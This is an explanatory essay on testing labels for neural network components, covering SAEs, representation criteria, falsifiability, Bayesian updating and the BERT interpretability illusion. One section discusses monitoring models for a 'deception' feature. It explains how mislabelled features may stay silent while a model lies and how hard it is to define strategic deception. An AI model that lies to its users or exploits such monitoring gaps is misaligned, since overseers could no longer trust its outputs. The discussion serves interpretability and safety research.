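# Testing What a Neural Network Component Represents

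## Components, concepts and the claim that one represents the other

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical values, called weights. Training sets these weights automatically, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits this work into three steps: dividing the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about the role of each part, and checking the hypothesis.

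A researcher's hypothesis about what part of a network represents is often only a word or two. For example, a researcher collects the sentences on which some part of a language model is most active, finds that nearly all of them mention dogs or horses, and writes down "animals". An interpretation is a description in words of what a part of the network represents, and a label is a short interpretation. Checking a label takes more care than writing one, because several concepts may fit what the researcher saw, and "represents" has at least three meanings, which call for different evidence.

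### From an input to an activation

A language model first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In the plainest kind of layer each unit, or neuron, multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

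output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A neuron's activation is its output for a given input. The neuron "fires" when its activation passes a threshold, which the researcher has to state. Language models also contain attention layers, which carry information from one token to another and output lists of numbers too. The model uses the last list to compute a probability for each possible next token.

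A layer's activations form a list of numbers, one per neuron. A direction assigns a weight to each neuron, and the activation along it is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. For example, if a direction gives weight 0.6 to one neuron, 0.8 to a second and 0 to the rest, and those two neurons have activations of 2 and 1, the activation along the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron corresponds to a direction that gives weight 1 to that neuron and 0 to the rest.

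In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the natural units of a network are features, directions that each stand for one property of the input, such as a curve at a particular angle or a floppy ear. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they also traced how simple curve detectors feed more sophisticated ones in a later layer, through positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. A circuit is a group of connected components, like these detectors, that together carry out one computation. They offered these ideas as deliberately speculative, and in January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition of "feature". In practice, researchers use the word for a direction in a layer's activations that they treat as one unit of meaning. "Component" is the general word for anything that someone claims has a meaning, whether a neuron, a direction,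 a feature or a circuit.

Single neurons would be the most convenient components to interpret, because the network's design already separates them. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). One possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. Sharing does little harm when each feature is rare, because two features on the same neuron will seldom be present together, and the activations of the other neurons in the layer are usually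 enough to tell which one is present.

Superposition may not be the only reason neurons have mixed meanings, since training can favour such neurons even without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with a single neuron, either on or off, and four equally common contexts that never occur together, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on only one context, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two of the contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7.

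A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for separating the mixture. It is a small additional network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the layer's list of activations, b is a constant list, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's activation on the current input. A penalty on the size of the f's pushes most of them to zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons. They focused on a set of 4,096 features and judged the typical one to be interpretable. They left open whether a model is really composed of such features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

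An SAE feature with a neat label is a better candidate for a unit of meaning than most neurons, but the label still needs checking. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the SAE had lost a good deal of what the layer contained.

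### Four interpretations of one component

Take an invented example. A researcher studies one component of a language model and finds that it fires on "dog", on "horse" and on "sparrow". The label "animal" suggests itself. At least four interpretations fit these observations:

- (A) The text refers to an animal.
- (B) An animal word occurs, whatever its sense.
- (C) The text refers to a living thing.
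- (D) The topic is pets and the countryside.

Each interpretation predicts that the component fires on all three words, so the words give no reason to prefer one interpretation to another. Testing fifty more names of familiar animals would not help either. The interpretations differ only in their predictions for other inputs, such as "cuckoo clock", which contains the name of a bird but refers to a piece of furniture. The label "animal" fits both A and B, so two researchers could agree on the label and still make different predictions about the component.

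The list is not complete. The component might be polysemantic, in which case A could be correct for every animal sentence but fail to cover a second, unrelated group of inputs that also activate the component.

### What "represents" can mean

Even if the concept were settled as A, the claim that the component represents animals could still mean that it responds to animals, that one can tell from its activation whether animals are present, or that the network uses it as a sign of animals. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels (information, usability and actual use), which match these claims fairly closely.

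A component responds to animals if its activation depends on whether the text refers to an animal. This is a weak claim. By the same standard, as Baker and colleagues point out, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. The claim can also be true of many concepts at once. Cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one carry information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects and bits of texture, and these correlations alone give no reason to prefer one description over the others. The same is true of the invented component. Sentences that refer to animals usually contain animal words, always refer to living things and quite often concern pets or the countryside, so a component that responds to any of these will correlate with all of them.

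To read animals off the activation, someone who sees only the number must be able to tell whether the text refers to an animal. They can't do this if the component also fires on many other texts, even if it fires reliably on animals. Whether a concept is readable also depends on the reader. The signals that leave the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, since the brain does identify it, but a simple decoder cannot extract that information. Researchers therefore usually keep the reader simple. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from activations, and often restrict it to a weighted sum of them. For a single component, the reader can be just a threshold on one number. If a probe fails, the concept may still be present in a form that the probe cannot read, or in other components.

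Both of these claims could be true of a component that tracks animals perfectly but has no effect on later layers. The network uses the component as a sign of animals only if the activation affects later processing in a way that is appropriate when an animal is present. Baker and colleagues illustrate this distinction with the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that is active when people look at faces. Recordings of its activity show that it carries information about faces. The evidence that the brain uses this information comes from interventions. Electrical stimulation of the region makes people see something face-like, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

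Evidence that a network uses a component does not settle which concept the component represents, however. Researchers have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap at prey, but they still disagree about what exactly it represents. Likewise, if switching off the invented component made a language model worse at continuing sentences about dogs, that would be evidence that the component does something, but it would be consistent with A, B, C and D. One needs to know both what the component distinguishes and whether that distinction has effects.

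### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), turned ideas of this kind into tests for language models. Harding considers a model performing a task, where the earlier layers turn each input into a list of activations and the later layers turn that list into an output. The activations represent a property of the inputs if they meet three criteria: they carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform the task, and they could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

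The information criterion is met if a trained probe can predict the property on inputs outside its training data. Harding's justification comes from information theory. The mutual information between the property Z and the activations h is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The probe's expected loss can never be smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information. If half of all texts refer to an animal, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about animals.

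To establish use, Harding requires an intervention. The researcher alters the activations so that they carry less information about the property, while changing the information about other properties as little as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in an expected way. In an example Harding credits to a referee, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the later layers use information in the activations that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two words to about 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also count as worse performance, but it would not be evidence about singular and plural. For the invented component, the expected damage would be to continuations that depend on there being an animal, such as "beak" after "The sparrow opened its".

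Misrepresentation can explain a model's errors. In another of Harding's examples, BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and leaves the rest unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the explanation passes the test.

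These tests are demanding, and Harding presents them as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. The same activations carry information about many properties, and no one can list all those that an intervention should leave unchanged. She describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. Other philosophers would choose different criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts nearly the same information condition and a closely related condition on use, but leaves out misrepresentation and objects to tying a general account of representation to particular tasks.

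Researchers testing labels have a practical reason to remember that a component can make mistakes. Baker and colleagues imagine a face region that responds to electrical outlets, which many people see as faces, exactly as it does to faces. If representing is only carrying information, the region makes no mistake, since it correctly represents "faces or face-like objects". We can call the response to the outlet an error only after saying what the region is for, such as identifying other people. The invented component raises the same difficulty, since firing on "cuckoo clock" is a mistake under A but correct under B. A researcher who can decide afterwards that the component represented "animals and some clocks" all along can never be wrong about what it represents.

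### What a wrong label can cost

A mistaken label matters more for a component labelled "deception" than for one labelled "animal". Bricken and colleagues write that a good decomposition would make it possible to monitor a network for the activation of a specific feature, and such a monitor could raise an alarm whenever the "deception" component fires. But as with "animal", the label has several possible interpretations. The component might fire when the model is misleading its user, when the text describes somebody being misled, or when words such as "lie" and "trick" occur. In the last two cases, the monitor would raise an alarm during a summary of *Othello* and could fail to raise one when the model lies fluently. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported a similar failure in *The Secret Agenda*, in preliminary work with small samples, where features with automatically generated labels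 related to deception mostly failed to fire while models lied in a game.

Deception is also much harder to test for than references to animals, because anyone can check whether a sentence refers to a horse. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need, which are cases they can confidently call deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to produce a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. If developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, the model may simply have learned a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A model that lies because its instructions describe a fictional liar is also a doubtful case, since it may only be playing the part. Firing on such examples is therefore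 not enough to show that a detector would fire on strategic deception.

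## Writing an interpretation that can fail

When a researcher labels a component "animals", the label is still a guess. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often treated such guesses as conclusions. Wording like "this component represents animals" makes this easy to do, because readers can't tell which results would count against the claim.

### What a claim rules out

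The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, traced his interest in this problem to Vienna in 1919, where he worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper once told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately explained the case by the theory, though he had never seen the child, and when Popper asked how he could be so sure, he cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to think that the theory could accommodate any case. It could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. Both men would be said to suffer from feelings of inferiority and to need to prove their daring, whether by committing a crime or by attempting a rescue.

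Einstein's theory of gravitation could be refuted, unlike Adler's theory. It implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to the sun during an eclipse should appear slightly shifted away from it. Nobody before Einstein would have expected this, and photographs without the shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirming observation should count only when it results from a risky prediction, one that somebody unaware of the theory would have expected to fail. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he called a theory falsifiable if at least one possible observation would contradict it, and he called such observations its potential falsifiers.

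The label "animal" could be refuted, for example if the component did not fire on sentences about horses. But testing "sheep" after "dog" and "horse" has almost no chance of refuting it, since all four interpretations predict firing. Claims also differ in how much they rule out. "Responds to animals, among other things" rules out only a failure to fire on animals. "Responds to animals and nothing else" also rules out firing on clocks, trees and tractors, so it is easier to refute and more informative if it passes the tests.

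### Leavitt and Morcos's ladder

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) applied Popper's demand for falsifiability to the study of neural networks. Their worked example was the widespread idea that feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one property of the input such as a curve, are important to how a network functions. They started with a very weak version of this hypothesis and rewrote it three times.

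The very weak version of the claim is that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of the network's function. Nobody can test this, because it is unclear what it would mean for them not to be the foundation.

The weak version is that if selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. This prediction is specific and could fail, but confirming it would show little. Some selective neurons may turn up by chance, and the hypothesis includes no estimate of how many. It also leaves out why a network might contain selective neurons that it doesn't need. Elsewhere in their paper, Leavitt and Morcos mention a neuron in a text-prediction network that one group found to respond selectively to sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. When another group switched that neuron off, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

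The average version replaces "important" with "necessary" and specifies an experiment. If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy on test data, then ablating selective neurons (switching them off) should lower that accuracy. The hypothesis is now causal, and finding that ablation doesn't lower accuracy would contradict it.

The strong version specifies how much damage ablation should do and where. Ablating a curve-selective neuron should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, such as pictures of round objects, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos add a competing hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons. If so, removing the activity along a curve direction should do more damage than ablating single neurons. If researchers write down both predictions in advance, they can use the results to judge which explanation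 is better supported.

Leavitt and Morcos say that the strong version also separates necessity from sufficiency. A component is necessary for an effect if the effect disappears without it, and sufficient if activating the component is enough to produce the effect. Their two experiments don't quite achieve this separation, because both remove activity. Leavitt and Morcos write earlier in the paper that ablating single neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient. To test sufficiency, a researcher has to add activity where there was none.

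The same rewriting works for the invented component. "It is about animals" has no clear alternative. "If it represents animals, some sentences about animals will activate it" is a prediction, but the rival interpretations B, C and D lead to the same one. "If the network uses it to continue sentences about animals, switching it off will make 'beak' less likely after 'The sparrow opened its'" specifies an experiment and an expected result. A strong version would add the result expected under each rival interpretation. It would also claim both that switching the component off damages continuations that depend on an animal and that switching it on in a sentence without an animal produces such continuations. Either causal claim can be true without the other. For example, if a second component carries the same information, switching off the first may change nothing even though switching it on has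 a clear effect.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers could use interpretations to evaluate models, alongside benchmark scores, if the interpretations met three standards. An interpretation is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism each time they look and the interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if it specifies what should happen in conditions nobody has tried yet.

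Lee and colleagues' main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish grammar requires one. They imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and a single neuron that determines whether the translation uses the masculine "el". The neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it represents "male", the model is only expressing a gender it has already determined. No sentence from the training data can distinguish the two interpretations, and neither can switching the neuron off, because the neuron produces "el" under both. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would distinguish them.

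Lee and colleagues are inconsistent about whether reproducibility is enough to choose between the two interpretations. They first recommend choosing whichever is reproducible, and count holding up on unfamiliar inputs as part of reproducibility. Later they write that both interpretations are reproducible, and that researchers can choose between them only by testing their different predictions for unfamiliar inputs. The second account is more useful for testing labels, because a researcher can reproduce a finding many times on the same kind of sentence without learning which interpretation is correct.

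They also grade four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. Maps of a model's attention meet none of them. Probes are reproducible and might meet the other two standards. Concept bottleneck models, which experts force to make decisions through named concepts, are falsifiable and perhaps reproducible but not predictive. SAEs might be falsifiable and predictive, but Lee and colleagues judge them not reproducible, partly because the features depend on the data. They cite a refusal feature that researchers had identified from chat-formatted text, which failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The grades are opinions in a position paper, and a method's grade doesn't settle whether a particular claim made with it is testable.

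Sharkey and colleagues say that validating a description means testing how well it predicts the network's behaviour. A researcher can predict the component's activations on new inputs, or what switching the component off will change elsewhere in the network. A good description may also help explain the network's odd failures or construct an input that fools it. In one case they cite, researchers replaced parts of a curve detector with simple hand-built versions. Others have tried their methods on toy networks whose workings they already knew. The most demanding test Sharkey and colleagues list is a practical task where the interpretation competes with methods that don't use it, and they write that fair comparisons of this sort are still uncommon. They attribute the shortage of validation to the time and mental effort it takes.

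### A template, filled in for interpretation A

An author can make most of the necessary choices before running any test. The table shows these choices for interpretation A, that the text refers to an animal. All the numbers are invented.

| What to state | Interpretation A |
|---|---|
| Component | Feature 1,207 of one named SAE, on layer 8 of one named model |
| Kind of input | English sentences of ordinary prose, 10 to 30 words long |
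| Where to read the activation | At the noun under test, in sentences whose earlier words already settle its sense |
| What counts as firing | An activation above 2.0, a value chosen on other sentences |
| Must fire | On at least 90% of nouns that refer to an animal, including rare ones |
| Must not fire | On more than 30% of any of these groups: animal words in another sense ("cuckoo clock"), plants ("oak"), and farm or pet items that are not animals ("hay") |
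| What the output should do | With the component off, "beak" becomes less likely after "The sparrow opened its", while "twelve" stays about as likely after "The cuckoo clock struck". With it on, animal words become more likely in sentences that have none |
| When to give A up | If it fires on more than half of any must-not-fire group, or on fewer than half of the animal nouns, in two separate sets of sentences |

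The test sentence has to settle a word's sense before the word appears, because models that write text one token at a time compute each token's activations from that token and the ones before it. In "She bought a cuckoo clock", the model has not reached "clock" when it processes "cuckoo", so even a component that tracks animals well might fire there. Reading the activation at "clock" doesn't help, since a component that fires only on animal words would be silent there too. In "Of all the clocks in the shop, she chose the cuckoo clock", the word "clocks" settles the sense before "cuckoo" appears.

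Giving A up requires failures on a whole group of inputs, in two separate sets of sentences, because one odd result is weak evidence. Popper similarly argues in *Falsifiability* that scientists should reject a theory only when they have found a contradicting effect that others can reproduce, not because of a few stray observations. A result between 30% and 50% is inconclusive, and saying so in advance is better than arguing about it later.

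*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses a much narrower statement. It ties the explanation "years" to a single sentence, "The year after Y is", in which only Y changes. Y can be a year or another word that fits the gap, such as "college". The model must get every case right, so that nobody mistakes its errors for errors in the explanation. The causal claim then covers all pairs of these inputs. To test a pair, a researcher runs the model on one input, records the neuron's activation, and puts that value into the neuron while the model processes the other input. A failure is then very hard to explain away, but a neuron that passes could still behave differently in any other sentence.

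The interpretation should also predict a change in output that rival interpretations do not. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a case where two interpretations predict the same change. A feature that seems to represent reasoning may instead respond to a cue word that is common in written reasoning. Raising the feature makes the model more likely to write that word, and text containing the word tends to look more reflective, so both interpretations predict more reflective-looking output. The paper recommends paraphrasing the texts that activate such a feature most strongly and checking whether the feature still fires, though its results mainly concern interpretations that assign one meaning to one feature.

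### What one result is worth

Some results should change a researcher's mind far more than others, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose that A and B (an animal word occurs, whatever its sense) are the only candidates and start at 50% each. The researcher judges that silence on "cuckoo clock" has probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. If the component stays silent, Bayes' rule gives

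P(A | silence) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

so A rises from 50% to 89%. If the component fires instead, the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9, and A falls to 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%.

Now suppose the researcher tries one more sentence about a dog. Both interpretations give firing a probability of 0.95:

P(A | fires on a dog) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5

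Firing on a dog leaves the odds between the two interpretations unchanged, because only the ratio between the result's probabilities under each interpretation matters. That ratio is 1 to 1 for firing on a dog and 8 to 1 for silence on "cuckoo clock".

The 89% depends on leaving out C (a living thing) and D (pets and the countryside). If all four interpretations start at 25%, and silence on "cuckoo clock" has probability 0.8 under A, C and D, then silence raises those three only to 32% each and lowers B to 4%. The calculation also omits any interpretation that nobody has thought of, so its results depend on how complete the list of rivals is.

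Repeating a test also adds less evidence when both results might have the same cause. If silence on "bull market" were independent evidence with the same probabilities, the two silences together would favour A by 64 to 1, or about 98%. But the component might be silent both times because its threshold is too high for it to fire on much at all.

The probabilities are judgements, so the researcher should write them down before looking at the result. Otherwise, after seeing the component fire on "cuckoo clock", the researcher can easily decide that firing was just as likely under A as under B. The ratio then becomes 1 to 1, and a result that should have lowered the probability of A from 50% to 18% leaves it unchanged.

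### Blaming something other than the label

Suppose the component is inactive on most sentences about wading birds, such as herons and flamingos. Someone defending A might reply that the threshold was too high or that the sentences were badly worded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out the physicist Pierre Duhem's explanation of why such replies are always available. Deriving a prediction from a hypothesis also takes auxiliary assumptions, for instance about the instruments and the surroundings, so a failed prediction means only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of their other beliefs.

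Sometimes a prediction fails because an auxiliary assumption is wrong. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. The same approach failed with Mercury. Astronomers proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun, but Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit without one. Both proposals were reasonable because astronomers could test them by looking for the planet.

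When a prediction fails, a researcher can rarely blame measurement error, because the same input produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding. They can more easily blame the threshold, the wording or gaps in what the model has learned, but they can check each of these. For example, if they suspect that the model hasn't learned what a heron is, they can test whether it continues "The heron opened its" with "beak". If it does, that gap doesn't explain the failed prediction.

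Popper's rule in *Falsifiability* was to accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the theory more testable. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 for wading birds alone would protect A without making it more testable. Lowering it for every input would make A more testable, because the component might then count as firing on clocks and hay as well as herons, and firing on clocks or hay would be evidence against A.

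Duhem's argument also weakens Sharkey and colleagues' advice that a hypothesis is invalid if a second method of describing the component gives a different answer. The disagreement shows that something is wrong, but the error may be in the second method.

### Widening the label afterwards

An author can also keep the result and change the label, for instance to "animals and some clocks" after the component fires on "cuckoo clock". Popper did not object to changing definitions, but in *Falsifiability* he insisted that doing so produces a modified theory, which scientists must examine again as if it were new. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos also required that a new theory predict facts its predecessor did not, and that some of those predictions come true.

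"Animals and some clocks" meets neither demand because it doesn't specify which clocks. A cuckoo clock usually has a wooden bird, so the author might instead propose "animals and likenesses of animals". That label makes new predictions. The component should fire on "china horse" and "the lion on the coat of arms", which A does not predict, and it should not fire on "bull market", which contains an animal word but refers to neither an animal nor a likeness of one. B predicts firing on all three phrases, so the revised label can still be tested against B.

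Narrowing a label works the same way. If the component doesn't fire on "beetle" and an author narrows the label to "animals with a backbone", the author should expect it to fire on trout but not on wasps or spiders.

In each case the author needs fresh inputs. The firing on "cuckoo clock" isn't evidence for "animals and likenesses of animals", because the author chose that label to fit it. Another option is to treat the component as polysemantic and write a separate interpretation for each group of inputs, each with its own list of what must and must not fire. For the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars, researchers can accept two meanings or look for a wider label that covers both. The test sentences that prompted a revision can't be used to test it, so an author who expects to revise should set aside several batches at the start and leave them unread.

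## What the strongest-activating examples show

To get a first label for a component, researchers usually run a large collection of texts or images through the network, record the component's activation on each one, and examine the ten or twenty inputs with the highest values. Whatever those inputs share becomes the label. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses this method on the features of an SAE for images. One feature fires very often on gull-like birds, while the top images for another share a white throat and black eyes.

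A researcher can also generate an input that activates the component as strongly as possible. Text generated this way is often ungrammatical, and *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) warns that the component may then be responding to something arbitrary, such as repetition.

Looking at the top examples is a good way to form hypotheses about what a feature represents. Few people would think to test whether a feature responds to white throats without having seen the images. But the same images also fit "black eyes", or a kind of bird that has both, and they don't show which of these the feature responds to.

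### What the list leaves out

Suppose the invented "animal" component fires on 50,000 words in a collection. The top ten examples are then only 0.02% of its activations, and the weaker ones can occur on quite different text. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as common and gives two examples. One feature's strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, but its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. Another looks like a Space Shuttle feature from its strongest activations, but it also fires more weakly on "shuttle" in a sentence unrelated to space and on "enterprise" where the word refers to an aircraft carrier.

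The first feature may represent international conflict, with nuclear weapons as the extreme case, or it may represent nuclear weapons, with the weaker activations being noise. The top examples fit both interpretations. Reading examples from the middle and bottom of the range at least shows that both are possible.

The list also can't include anything that the collection lacks. If the invented researcher uses farming magazines, they may never mention cuckoo clocks, and every animal word in them may refer to an animal. Interpretations A (the text refers to an animal) and B (an animal word occurs, whatever its sense) would then predict the same list.

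The list of strongest-activating examples omits near misses even when the collection contains them. A sentence about an oak tree stays off the list whether the component doesn't respond to oaks at all or fires on them at half strength, so the reader can't tell whether the component represents animals or living things. The reader also can't tell how many animals the component misses or how often it fires without one, because measuring either takes a count over many inputs.

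### One BERT neuron in several collections

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) repeated the sorting on several collections and got a different label from each. They gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They summarized each sentence by the 768 final-layer activations at a marker that BERT adds to every sentence.

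In the Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences described events and opened with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". In the novels, the top sentences described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a single clear pattern and had no reason to doubt that it described what the neuron represents.

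To find out how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people read each of 87 sets of ten sentences and note any pattern. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random from a collection. The readers knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Only one reader did | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
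|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the list for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top of the list for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The readers agreed on a pattern far more often in the strongest-activating examples than in randomly drawn ones, so they weren't simply imagining patterns everywhere. But the patterns varied between collections, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

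The top examples for random directions, each a random weighting of 768 neurons, looked as meaningful as those for single neurons, though nobody has a reason to think such a weighting is a unit of meaning. A clear theme in the top ten is therefore poor evidence that a particular neuron is dedicated to a concept.

### Why the themes appear and change

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations, which can all be true. One is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier they trained could identify a sentence's collection from its activations with high accuracy. Each sentence's activations can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space. The four collections occupy different regions of that space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction differ in kind from one collection to another.

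They also compared the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from different collections, two collections at a time. The ranges overlapped in 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the same difference between strong and weak activations seen in the nuclear weapons feature. Pooling the collections would not solve this, because the collection with the highest activations would fill the list.

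Different slices of English explain why the themes change. To explain why themes appear at all, Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten points farthest along a direction may be neighbours, and neighbours will share a theme even if it has nothing to do with the direction. For example, a cluster of song questions might lie at the edge of the Quora region. Those questions would top the list for neuron 221 even if songs became no more common as the neuron's activation rose from low to medium.

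If this is right, the top sentences for a direction with a clear theme should be about as close to each other as each is to its nearest neighbours in the whole space. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored how well the two sets of distances matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. Directions with a theme averaged 0.026 and directions without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically significant when all four collections are combined (p = 0.0004), but not at the 5% level in either Wikipedia collection alone. Both scores are very low, so clustering is probably not the full explanation.

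Unusual sentences don't seem to explain the changing themes, although they often appeared among the top examples. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. The themes still changed after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1%, and even the most distant 10%.

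Their remaining explanation is human error. Six people did the reading, and they reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

BERT's neurons may still be meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend appeared in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, when chance alone would produce almost none. The words that showed it for the most neurons were mostly common ones, such as "can", "is" and "that". A neuron may well have a consistent relationship with "can" that someone reading ten questions about songs would not notice.

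### How far the finding extends

The study covers one model from 2018, mostly its final layer, and looks informally at two earlier layers. It also assigns one activation to a whole sentence, whereas researchers usually read SAE features at each token. Features chosen for having a single meaning might be less likely to show different themes in different collections, but we can't determine that from the BERT figures.

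Later papers have interpreted the result differently. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons* takes it to mean that none of the concepts found in the separate collections reflects what a neuron encodes. This is stronger than Bolukbasi and colleagues' own claim, since they also found directions that behaved consistently across the collections.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its method may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, on the expectation that they behave more consistently than neurons in general. It also takes its examples from The Pile, a large mixture of smaller datasets, and each set of top examples came from at least two of them. Using at least two datasets is reasonable but not a strong safeguard, because they can still be similar. The paper itself says that the illusion could occur if,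 for instance, a neuron's highest activations came only from ordinary prose.

Researchers will expose many bad labels if they use several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, and read examples from the whole range of activations. A harder problem remains even if they know the component's activation on every possible input.

### The frog's "bug perceivers"

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. They placed a metal hemisphere in front of the eye and moved small objects around its inner surface with a magnet on the outside. They named each fibre after the quality that excited it most. Researchers now apply the same rule when they name a network component from its top examples.

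Lettvin and colleagues found that fibres of one type responded strongly to a small dark object moving through their part of the visual field. They also tested similar stimuli. The fibres did not respond to a large dark square that entered edge first, but did respond when it entered corner first. Waving a colour photograph of flowers and grass produced no response. Moving a fly-sized object across the photograph produced a strong response, which stopped when the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

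These tests show that the fibres don't respond to just anything dark or anything moving. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call them "bug perceivers", and suggested that their responses closely fit the description of a system for detecting a bug within reach.

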